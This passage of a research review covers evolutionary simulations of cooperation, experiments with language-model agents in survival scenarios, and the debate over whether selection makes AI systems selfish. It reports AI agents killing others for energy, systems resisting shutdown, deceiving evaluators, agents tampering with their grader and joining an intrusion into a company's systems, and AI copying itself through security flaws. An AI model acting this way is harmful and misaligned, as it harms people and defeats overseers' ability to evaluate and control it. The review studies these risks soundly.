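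Two further sets of runs gave better evidence about the cause. In one, agents could no longer recognise their own offspring. In the other, newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much of it occurred, but random birthplaces weakened it considerably more, which means that living near relatives mattered more than recognising them.

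Plants in this world appear at the same rate in every empty cell, however few plants are left. Because agents can't ruin the food supply, the experiment concerns care for offspring and doesn't show whether parents would preserve the supply for them.

### Why shorter lives can win

An agent can also leave food to its descendants by dying. *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015) found that shorter lifespans can evolve for this reason, even when they bring the individual no compensating benefit.

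Each site in their model is empty, holds food, or holds food and a consumer. Food spreads only into neighbouring empty sites, and consumers place offspring only on neighbouring food. At every step a consumer has a chance v of using up its food, which kills it and leaves the site empty. It also has a chance q of dying of internal causes, which leaves the food in place. Both q and the rate of reproduction are heritable. A consumer with a q of zero never dies of internal causes, and the researchers call it immortal.

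An immortal consumer can only die by exhausting its site, so it always leaves bare ground. If v is 0.1 and q is 0.2, only about a third of consumers exhaust their sites and the rest leave food behind. A mutation for longer life then plays out as follows:

1. The mutant lives longer than its neighbours and has more time to place offspring on the food around it.
2. Its descendants inherit the long lifespan, and more of them stay until their sites are bare.
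3. Food can return only from a neighbouring site, so bare ground builds up around the family and recovers slowly.
4. The descendants find fewer places to put their own offspring, and their numbers fall.
5. Shorter-lived consumers, whose surroundings still contain food, spread into the area as it recovers.

Some long-lived mutants in the simulations had more descendants than their rivals for hundreds of generations before their lines declined. An observer who counted descendants after one generation, or even after 50, would have wrongly predicted that these mutants would win.

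Werfel and colleagues also placed single newcomers in established populations of immortal consumers and counted how often their descendants took over completely. Some newcomers could have descendants that evolved internal death, while the others and all their descendants stayed immortal.

| Food growth rate | Chance of using up a site (v) | Takeovers per 100,000, internal death can evolve | Takeovers per 100,000, always immortal |
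|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,510 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1,230 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2,120 | 7 |

In the reverse test, immortal consumers never took over a population with internal death in several million attempts.

The researchers compared 25 combinations of food growth and consumption. Consumers with internal death persisted in all 25, but the researchers report no stable immortal population in eight of them, all with slow-growing food.

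Limited lifespans evolved in nearly every variant of the model, including ones with moving consumers, sexual reproduction and gradual ageing. They didn't evolve when offspring could land almost anywhere, because a consumer's descendants were no more likely than others to inherit the food it left. They also didn't evolve when food was so abundant that no consumer could run short. Adding deaths from outside causes, such as predators, reduced the internal death rate and left the total death rate about the same.

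Fitness based on an agent's own lifespan would instead copy the immortal consumers first. In the model, a long life helps only to the extent that it leads to surviving descendants, and beyond a certain length it reduces their number. Selection among agents that must survive to reproduce therefore needn't produce the longest possible lifespans.

Werfel and colleagues argue that kin selection alone can't explain the result, because kin selection usually concerns relatives alive at the same time, while the benefit here may arrive many generations later. They say that extending the term to all future descendants would make it mean the same as evolution. Whether the result counts as kin selection is partly a matter of definition, since the descendants that inherit the food are relatives and the effect disappears when families scatter.

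The claim that real animals age partly for this reason is more contentious. In the standard theories, ageing persists because selection is weak late in life, or because genes that cause it bring benefits earlier. On this view, a mutant that escaped programmed death would live longer at the others' expense and spread. The simulations show that this objection fails where births are local and food can run out, but they can't establish how many species live in such conditions.

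### Programs that could steal but mostly don't

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, went further by making reproduction itself something that had to evolve. Their simulation starts with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes of machine code. No program has a built-in command for copying itself. In each round, the simulation gives every program 24 units of energy and joins it to a partner so that each can read and overwrite the other. A program reproduces if it happens to contain instructions that write its own code over its partner's.

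Executing an instruction uses 1 unit of energy, and the partner with more energy is more likely to execute the next one. Programs can also steal energy from their partners. In the main experiments, a program that takes 16 units gains only 12.8, and the other 3.2 are lost. Stealing gives a program more energy than not stealing, whatever its partner does, but when both partners steal, they destroy energy that both could have used.

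Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes, and stealing stayed rare, even when the simulation drew partners at random and programs couldn't remember earlier encounters. To check that mutations weren't just breaking the stealing code, Jha and colleagues turned mutation off and added small numbers of working copiers and stealing instructions to a random population, where thieves remained below 20%.

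One proposed explanation is starvation. A thief that takes too much may run the pair out of energy before it finishes copying itself. In the paper's simplified theory, this happens when

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

where ε is the energy each program receives, L is the number of copying steps, δ is the amount stolen at each step and α is the share the thief keeps. For an 11-step copier that keeps 80%, the limit is a theft of about 17 units. This fits a sharp drop in stealing that the researchers saw without mutation when they raised the theft from 16 to 32.

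Another of their experiments fits the formula poorly. They varied both α and δ, with ten runs for each combination. According to the formula, an 11-step copier should starve at thefts of about 4.5 units if thieves keep 25%, but only at about 67 if they keep 95%. Thieves should therefore do much worse in the first case. Yet they averaged 21% of the population in the first case and 20% in the second. Nor did larger thefts consistently reduce their numbers:

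| Amount stolen | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that the waste from stealing can't alone explain why stealing is suppressed, and that evolving methods of replication probably matter too. For example, a well-supplied program that doesn't steal can overwrite a thief before the thief finishes.

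The result also depends on the rules. In one variation, the partner with more energy always ran first, and programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. When each theft took a fixed 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When the main world supplied more energy to some places than others, populations whose members interacted only with neighbours kept more energy and evolved more complex code than populations with random partners, which ended up with simple, low-energy programs.

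In this study, a program counts as cooperative if it merely avoids stealing while copying itself, even though it still reproduces by erasing its partner. Because the number of programs never changes and the outside energy supply never runs out, the study provides evidence about wasteful theft but can't show whether a population would avoid extinction.

### Separating the causes

Waibel and colleagues could set relatedness and the value of sharing directly and see the effect. In the simulations above, by contrast, behaviour changes the food supply, the food supply changes the number of agents, and both change which agents meet, so a pattern at the end of a run can have several causes.

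Theory predicts that altruistic robots will travel less, because staying close to home keeps relatives together. In Montanier and Bredeche's 2013 study, however, robots in harsh conditions that left 40 units of each food item travelled more widely than those that left 5. The two populations also differed in how much food was available and how many robots were active. The researchers then put evolved robots from both into the same easy environment, switched off reproduction and kept them running even without energy. In this test, the robots from the more altruistic populations travelled less, as the theory predicts.

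This kind of test compares evolved behaviours under equal conditions, but it can't show why they evolved. To find out, researchers have to change one rule and rerun evolution from the start, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues did with birthplaces. The same change in Hamon and colleagues' world would help to show whether agents spare food because of their offspring. It would need many more than the original five runs, since most of those collapsed and the two that survived may not be typical.

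Jha and colleagues instead built a simpler model to study one possible cause, the order of events. Its agents always cooperate or always defect, and agents with more energy are more likely to replicate. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose half a unit each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 units and the cooperator loses 2. Defectors take over if the selection of which agent replicates comes after this exchange, but cooperators take over if it comes before, even with the same payoffs. Cooperation also prevailed when agents could inherit different orders and the order itself evolved.

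The order of events can thus reverse the outcome, but this doesn't prove that the order suppressed stealing among the machine-code programs. Those programs' chances of acting change after every instruction, so stealing energy helps a program immediately, much as in the version of the simple model where defectors win. To settle the question, researchers would have to record when the evolved programs copy and when they steal, then force them to follow a different order.

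## Experiments on survival with language-model agents

The evolved networks in the previous section started with random weights, so any skill at surviving had to develop during the simulation. An agent built on a large language model starts with a model that has already been trained to predict huge amounts of human text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. If the agent receives a message that it is low on energy and that food lies to the east, it will probably go east on the first step, before any selection has occurred.

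This prior training makes it hard to attribute behaviour to a fitness measure. If a language-model agent leaves food for others, the cause could be the human text, the developer's later training, the wording of the prompt or selection within the experiment. To isolate selection, an experimenter has to keep the model and prompt the same and change only what gets copied.

### What can spread in each study

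Four studies put language models into situations where agents can die or a shared resource can run out. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) observed agents that had no goal or fitness score. *The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) compared a language model with an evolved network in a text adventure. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents different moral instructions and let them reproduce. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who copy one another's choice of AI assistant.

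| Study | Language models | What can spread | What makes it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | nothing, since all agents in a run are alike | no selection |
| Waldner and Miikkulainen | GPT-4o | the wiring and weights of a small separate network | accuracy at predicting survival |
| Zhou and colleagues | mainly GPT-5-mini | a moral instruction | surviving and having children |
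| Willis and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | a choice of model and attitude | the agent's own payoff |

Selection doesn't change the language model itself in any of the four studies. The models are also old or small by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the model versions Masumori and Ikegami used date from October 2024 to May 2025. The GPT-5-mini version is from August 2025. Willis and colleagues used inexpensive models that were current in early 2026 and set them to low reasoning effort to save money.

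### Killing and sharing without selection

Masumori and Ikegami's world resembles Sugarscape. Agents on a grid use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and they gain 50 from each food source. The researchers set no goal in the prompt, but they told agents that they die if their energy runs out and that they can kill others to take their energy. They also tried milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", and saw similar tendencies.

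GPT-4o-mini agents with plenty of food reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially. This isn't evolution in the sense used so far, because every agent ran the same model under the same rules, so there were no heritable differences for selection to act on.

The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Killing the other agent would roughly double the time an agent had left. In a separate test, the researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or blocked by poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill the agent.

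| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Shared energy | Kept to the task, safe path | Kept to the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
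| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which fits six trials per condition. With samples this small, even a fall as large as GPT-4o's, from 83% to 17% (five attacks in six trials to one), would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models survival instincts, but a single instinct is hard to square with the results in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in most trials and usually refused to cross the poison. Refusing is also ambiguous evidence of self-preservation, because an agent that expects to die on the way may refuse because it judges that it can't deliver the treasure.

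All eight models learned from large amounts of human text, yet their attack rates ranged from 0% to 83%, so human text alone doesn't explain the differences between them either. Later training by the developers is a plausible cause, though the experiment can't confirm it. The paper also links aggression to larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, because the aggression mostly disappeared when they described the situation as a game. This change could equally mean that GPT-4o produces whatever behaviour seems typical of the kind of scene in the prompt.

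### A text adventure that grows more dangerous

In Waldner and Miikkulainen's experiment, one copy of GPT-4o acts as a storyteller, writing a scene with four possible actions. It labels each action with whether the player would survive and how ethical the action is, on a scale from 100 for love to 0 for cruelty and selfishness. The agent receives the scene, estimates its chance of surviving each action and chooses based on those estimates.

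The three kinds of agent were a small evolved neural network, a similar network trained by a standard statistical method, and GPT-4o itself. The researchers raised the danger by changing a number in the storyteller's prompt from 2 to 5 to 8 out of 10, and the agents played 500 scenes at each level. After each level, the evolved network went through 25 generations of selection. A final test of 300 scenes mixed the danger levels.

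The program scored each candidate network's fitness by how accurately it predicted survival in 30 samples from recorded games, not by lifespan or ethics.

| Danger | Mean ethical score of choices that led to survival | Mean ethical score of choices that led to death |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The ethical choice was usually the safe one in the safest stories, but it was more likely to be fatal in the most dangerous ones. The storyteller's prompt helped produce this pattern. The storyteller was told to create no overall link between ethics and survival, but was also told that ethical decisions are generally harder to reconcile with immediate survival when danger is high.

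In the final test, all three agents chose less ethically as danger rose. The correlation between danger and ethical score was −0.88 for GPT-4o and −0.74 for the statistically trained network, both significant. For the evolved network it was −0.94, but that figure appears to be based on only three averages and was not significant (p = 0.23).

The results from Waldner and Miikkulainen's evolved networks give little support to their conclusion that selecting for survival inherently raises the risk of unethical behaviour. Within each round of evolution, a network's fitness had almost no correlation with the ethics of its choices (−0.03, 0.03 and 0.03), so selection wasn't favouring the less ethical networks. GPT-4o showed the clearest decline in ethical behaviour, although the experiment did not subject it to selection.

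The evolved network may not have learned much about survival. An agent that gave every action a 50% chance would have a prediction loss of 0.69 per action, or 2.8 if the program adds up all four. The evolved network's average losses ran from 2 to 8, while GPT-4o's were around 0.5. GPT-4o also had an advantage because the same model wrote the stories. A random agent in the same scenes would have been a useful control, since it would show how far ethical scores fall just because the storyteller offers different choices.

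### Four moral types

Zhou and colleagues included inheritance in their simulation of hunter-gatherers, who collect plants, hunt, talk, share health points, rob and fight. An agent dies when its health reaches zero or when it passes the age of 20 steps. If it is old enough and has at least 12 health points, it can use 10 of them to produce a child. This rule resembles a minimal criterion, with the large difference that the heritable trait is a paragraph of instructions. Each child receives its parent's moral type unchanged, so no new type can appear.

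- *Selfish* agents want a long life and many children, but help nobody, including those children.
- *Kin-focused* agents care for their family and may rob or kill anyone else.
- *Reciprocal* agents help those who help others in return.
- *Universal* agents help everyone and never rob or fight, even after an attack.

Each run starts with two agents of each type and lasts 80 steps. In the baseline setting, food is plentiful, agents can see one another's moral types, and they have two rounds of talking and sharing before each round of hunting or gathering. Three other settings each change one thing, by halving the food, allowing only one round of talking, or hiding the moral types. The table shows how often each type still had living members at the end.

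| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less talking | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All runs | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst overall, but not in every setting. They tied with reciprocal agents in the baseline, and they outlasted kin-focused agents in one run each of the scarce-food and less-talking settings. With four runs per setting, a gap of one run means very little. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the baseline with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents again did best.

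The selfish type is also a poor model of an agent scored on its own success. A newborn has only 3 health points and loses about one per step, and selfish parents have instructions to leave it to fend for itself, so their lineage would struggle even if every other agent were cooperative. Kin-focused agents are just as free to exploit strangers, but they feed their young, and they were the most frequent survivors in the baseline. The baseline result looks more like kin selection than an advantage of cooperating with everyone.

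The instructions also encourage agents to punish free riders. Agents of every type must record on a memory form whether the hunter who made the kill shared the meat fairly, and the form includes an instruction to start planning retaliation after three steps without a share. The exclusion of selfish hunters is therefore partly built into the prompt.

### Selfish agents that attacked each other

When food was scarce, some selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that these were dangerous competitors who would never help them. Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging. Kin-focused agents also sometimes attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. The conference version, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presents self-purging as one of two central mechanisms, while *Why Are We Moral?* treats it as an additional observation.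 Both describe the killings as rare, so the killings can't explain most of the selfish agents' failures.

Killing another agent uses up the attacker's own health. Each attack takes 1 health point from the attacker and succeeds 60% of the time between equals. A successful attack removes 6 points from the victim but gives the attacker nothing. To kill an agent with 20 points, a lone attacker needs four successful attacks, or about seven attempts on average.

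Selfish agents did badly even without other types to exclude them. In a world with only selfish agents, the population boomed and then nearly died out. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agents' failure to hunt together once the plants had run out. This was a single run, but it suggests that lack of cooperation hurt selfish agents more than murder did.

### Copying the assistants that earn most

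Willis and colleagues used an explicit score. They asked each model to write a strategy for a game in plain language and then turn it into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish attitude, using words such as "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". This produced 9,216 strategies across three games. Because the code runs without the language model, hundreds of agents can play using little compute.

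In the first game, players pay into a public fund that grows and is split equally. In the second, at least half of them must contribute to avert a disaster. In the third, they harvest a stock that regrows. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, every agent plays at least four games in random groups. Each user then compares payoffs with a random peer and may adopt that peer's model and attitude. The chance of switching is 50% if the payoffs are equal and rises to at most 73% if the peer did much better. A user who switches draws a new strategy for that model and attitude instead of copying the peer's code. In this report's terms, this is individual selection in mixed groups, based on each agent's own payoff, though no agent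 can die.

After 2,000 generations, group size had made a large difference:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the worst possible result to the best. The figures are averages over 100 runs. They varied with the strength of selection, but the risk was still greater in larger groups.

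### Why greed pays in large groups

The shared stock starts full, with 4 units per player. Each round, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock, and a greedy player takes all of it. The remaining stock can at most triple before the next round, so it can last only if more than two thirds of the players are restrained. The table gives calculated totals for players who never change their behaviour.

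| Group size | Greedy players | Each greedy player earns | Each restrained player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 64 | 0 | – | 40 |
| 64 | 1 | 79 | 39 |
| 64 | 2 | 78 | 39 |

In a group of 64, turning greedy nearly doubles a player's income and barely reduces what the others earn. In a group of four, the first greedy player gains only 15%, and a second player who turned greedy would cut its own income from 23 to 12. Own-payoff scoring therefore limits greed in small groups, as it did on the two-agent pasture. Willis and colleagues instead attribute this to group selection, because small random groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which do very well together. The two explanations are compatible, since greedy players always earn twice as much as their groupmates and restraint can spread only through differences between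 groups.

Prior training still matters, because selection can only choose among strategies the models have already written. Willis and colleagues measured how often each set of strategies cooperates across all possible histories of a shorter four-player game. In the shared-stock game, Gemini's collective strategies held back 33% of the time, only slightly more than Claude's selfish ones at 28%, while GPT's collective strategies held back 67%. The word in the prompt is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour unless one also knows the model.

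The final populations show the same pattern. With groups of four, 84% of users in the shared-stock game ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the selfish and collective attitudes. The stock still did well, so Gemini's selfish strategies evidently did little damage in small groups. In groups of 64, even groups using only its collective strategies reached just half of the possible welfare.

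### Where the results clash

Selfish agents usually died out among Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers but took over Willis and colleagues' large groups. One important difference is that the hunter-gatherers can recognise individuals. They remember who kept the meat and can refuse to hunt with that agent again, even when moral types are hidden. Willis and colleagues' agents know only a total, so they can't punish a greedy player without hurting everyone else. The studies also differ in group size, and only the hunter-gatherers have children, whom selfish agents can neglect. No experiment has changed these features one at a time.

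Killing was common for some of Masumori and Ikegami's language models and rare in Zhou and colleagues' world. The two studies used different models, but the rewards for killing also differed. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, one attack kills and gives the attacker all the victim's energy, while in Zhou and colleagues' world, killing takes several blows and yields nothing. Sugarscape societies with fixed rules were also sensitive to the reward, collapsing more often when killing brought in more loot.

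Two of the studies tested GPT-4o, and in both it behaved worse when survival was at stake. In one, adding a sentence about a game to the prompt removed most of its attacks, but in Waldner and Miikkulainen's openly fictional adventure, its ethical scores still fell as danger increased. Neither result involved selection, so both describe only how one 2024 model responds to prompts.

Willis and colleagues' results are the only ones that can be attributed to a known score with much confidence, because the set of strategies stayed fixed while their shares changed. The researchers warn that copying successful assistants could start a race to the bottom. None of the four studies scored language-model agents on their group's average or on the other members' results. A small change to Willis and colleagues' simulation could test the group average by having users compare their groups' mean payoffs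 instead of their own, although it would be difficult to tell how much each assistant contributed to the mean in groups of 64.

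## The argument over whether selection will make AI systems selfish

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users copied the AI assistants that earned the most, and in large groups this favoured greedy ones. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that real companies and armed forces will likewise copy whichever AI systems work best for them. He expects this to favour systems that behave selfishly towards people, even if no developer wants that.

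### From copying to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and argues that AI systems will meet all of them.

1. *Variation.* Developers build many AI systems, which differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
2. *Inheritance.* New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
3. *Differential spread.* People copy, imitate and deploy some systems more than others.

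The next premise is that selfish traits often help a system spread. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it propagates the system's own information, often at others' expense, regardless of what the system intends. For example, a system deeply entangled in a company's daily work is more likely to still be running years later than one that is easy to switch off. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes get better results.

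Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms behind cooperation among animals won't protect people. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar systems. Group selection would favour including people in a group only if they made it more successful. Reciprocity would last only as long as people had something to offer.

The strength of selection depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones there are and how hard their developers compete. One of Hendrycks's main recommendations is therefore that companies and countries cooperate to reduce competition.

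### The breeding reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made most dogs friendly, because a dog that attacks people rarely reproduces. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by that test, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

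Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic, which is a different problem from selfishness.

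Hendrycks had already answered the breeding objection by arguing that people who choose AI systems are often under pressure to pick whatever keeps them competitive, so competition determines much of what they choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Hendrycks gives a less reassuring example from the car industry, where Volkswagen installed software that lowered emissions only during official tests.

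Markets can select for safety when the people choosing a product notice its failures and suffer from them. For example, passengers hear about plane crashes and avoid airlines that have them. But Volkswagen's extra exhaust mostly harmed people other than the cars' buyers, and emissions tests missed it. Both conditions may also fail for AI.

### Who sets the fitness measure

The two sides agree that some AI systems will leave more copies than others, but disagree about what determines the fitness measure. Boudry and Friederich think developers, customers and regulators set it and can include obedience in it. Hendrycks thinks competition determines most of it, because a developer that rejects a profitable trait falls behind one that accepts it.

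Both views can be right, because selection acts at two levels. A company chooses among its candidate systems using its own score, and customers then choose among companies. A company may select for honesty and still lose customers to a rival whose less honest system looks more impressive.

Control over copying also doesn't guarantee a good result. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) writes that only blind evolution tends to produce selfishness. The robot experiments and the hen calculations suggest this is too strong, because selecting the best individuals from groups of strangers could favour behaviour that harmed the group even when people controlled all the breeding. The breeding reply is stronger if it relies on the breeders' foresight, because breeders who notice such harm can change the score, which blind selection cannot do.

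Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think some current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite themselves. Boudry (2026), in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still choose the coding tests that determine which of these agents have offspring.

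Müller and colleagues also object that many users, hobbyists and rival companies now select among AI systems, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that varied preferences should favor different traits in different AI systems. This variety is a good reason to doubt that all systems will become power-hungry, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will share traits that help under almost any preference, such as seeming to have done a job well.

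### Effects and motives

In everyday speech, "selfish" describes a motive, but Hendrycks uses it to describe an effect. An act can be selfish in one sense but not the other. A parent who feeds a child out of love has an altruistic motive, but the feeding also spreads the parent's genes. A firefighter who took the job only for the pay and dies saving a stranger's children had a selfish motive, but the rescue helps spread the stranger's genes instead of the firefighter's own.

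One reply to Hendrycks uses this distinction to question the inference from selfish effects to selfish motives. If people prefer to keep and copy systems that seem to care about them, real concern for people helps a system spread. Selection for spreading is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect AI systems that care only about themselves. Much of Hendrycks's worry still applies, however, because a system can displace or mislead people without any selfish motive.

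Selection can't favour a system that cares about people over one that behaves well only when it expects a test if both behave identically in the tests, because they get the same score. This applies to group-average and others-only fitness too, since they reward effects on others only in the situations that the program scores. Hendrycks therefore recommends examining systems internally as well, but warns that a system that honestly misjudges its own plans could pass an honesty check.

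In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can also go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, a system that misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If the same trait gives it 11% more copies whenever it passes, selection slightly favours it over a system that never misbehaves.

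### Systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's successors get. People therefore control how much each system reproduces, as breeders do, but not how its successors vary.

Each program in the model can propose several successors, each with a fixed probability. Its fitness, f, is the computing power that people allocate to those successors. A successor may differ greatly from its parent, so Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree in which evolution never returns to an earlier program.

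Long-run success depends on a program's lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's line triples and then stays the same size, so B's line overtakes it in the seventh generation and keeps growing.

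Fitness may not rise in this model, because programs can keep designing worse successors. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking, under which every program has a minimum chance, η, of producing a successor that has the same fitness and only copies itself. These locked successors preserve earlier gains. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population eventually comes close to f*, the highest fitness that programs can reach.

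Harris then asks whether fitter programs are more useful to people. Let μ(f) be the expected usefulness of a program with fitness f. If μ is continuous and bounded, average expected usefulness approaches μ(f*), but that limit may not be the highest value of μ. For example, if fairly persuasive assistants help their users and extremely persuasive ones mislead them, rewarding persuasiveness will push the population past the most useful level.

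The result can also fail in two other ways. If a single bad program can do unlimited harm, even a tiny share of such programs may outweigh everything else. And if fitness has no upper limit, very successful programs can keep producing many poor successors, so a large share of the population may have low fitness even when the average is enormous.

### When deception earns copies

Harris also models a fitness score that evaluators can inflate by mistake. Fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators, and the two traits evolve independently. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their highest reachable values.

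Suppose a capable, honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 14 because deception earns it 4 more points. If their descendants keep these fitness values, the ratio of honest to deceptive programs falls by 29% per generation. After ten generations, it is about 3.5% of its starting value.

This result weakens Boudry and Friederich's answer to the problem of deception. They argue that a system which hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. They also know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it. But in Harris's model, deception includes any trait that makes evaluators rate a program too highly, whether or not the program has a hidden aim. The model shows how such a trait could spread even though people control all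 the copying.

However, the model assumes that deception gives a program an advantage. Boudry argues that in practice it is a disadvantage, because AI companies retrain systems that behave deceptively. In the example above, if programs caught deceiving evaluators leave no copies, deception is an advantage only when evaluators catch fewer than 29% of deceivers. Better detection can therefore reverse the direction of selection, but any deception that evaluators can't detect still has an advantage.

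Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a capability evaluation at OpenAI that year in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that automated graders can be targets too, though it doesn't show that selection produced the behaviour.

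Harris's programs can't communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do, but real systems can do at least some of these things. A more capable system may also be better at deception, which would contradict the assumption that capability and deception evolve independently.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao use their own model to ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In the model, some running copies of a system, called aligned instances, spend part of their resources on people, while self-directed instances spend everything on making more copies. If all AI lineages share the benefits of a thriving human population, aligned instances give up resources without gaining an advantage over self-directed ones, just as an agent does when it limits its grazing on a shared pasture.

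Helping can spread if people reward the helpers in particular. In the model, they do this by restoring aligned instances after failures that hit many copies of a system at once. For example, suppose that good and bad generations alternate. In a good generation, each self-directed instance leaves three copies and each aligned instance leaves one. In a bad generation, every instance fails and people restore only the aligned ones. An entirely self-directed lineage dies out in the first bad generation, and an entirely aligned lineage never grows. A lineage in which three quarters of the instances are aligned in each generation grows by 12.5% every two generations. If people restored all instances alike, the self-directed lineage would grow fastest.

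The advantage therefore depends on people correctly identifying which AI systems help, and on those systems needing people to restore them. Lo and Zhao compare accurate targeting to relatedness in Hamilton's rule, since both direct benefits to those who help. But AI systems may learn to restore themselves. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

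Punishing self-directed systems works only within limits, because weak penalties don't deter them and strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation favour systems that fake compliance or evade control. If control later ends and people no longer reward helpful systems, the helpful behaviour gradually disappears. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little of it to prevent human decline. These conditions come from a simplified model, so they don't predict how likely any of the outcomes is.

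### Systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human control. Such systems might evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

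The remaining dispute is about how close this is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. These abilities didn't evolve, but they could allow evolution to begin. Imperfect attempts to eliminate such systems would then favour the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

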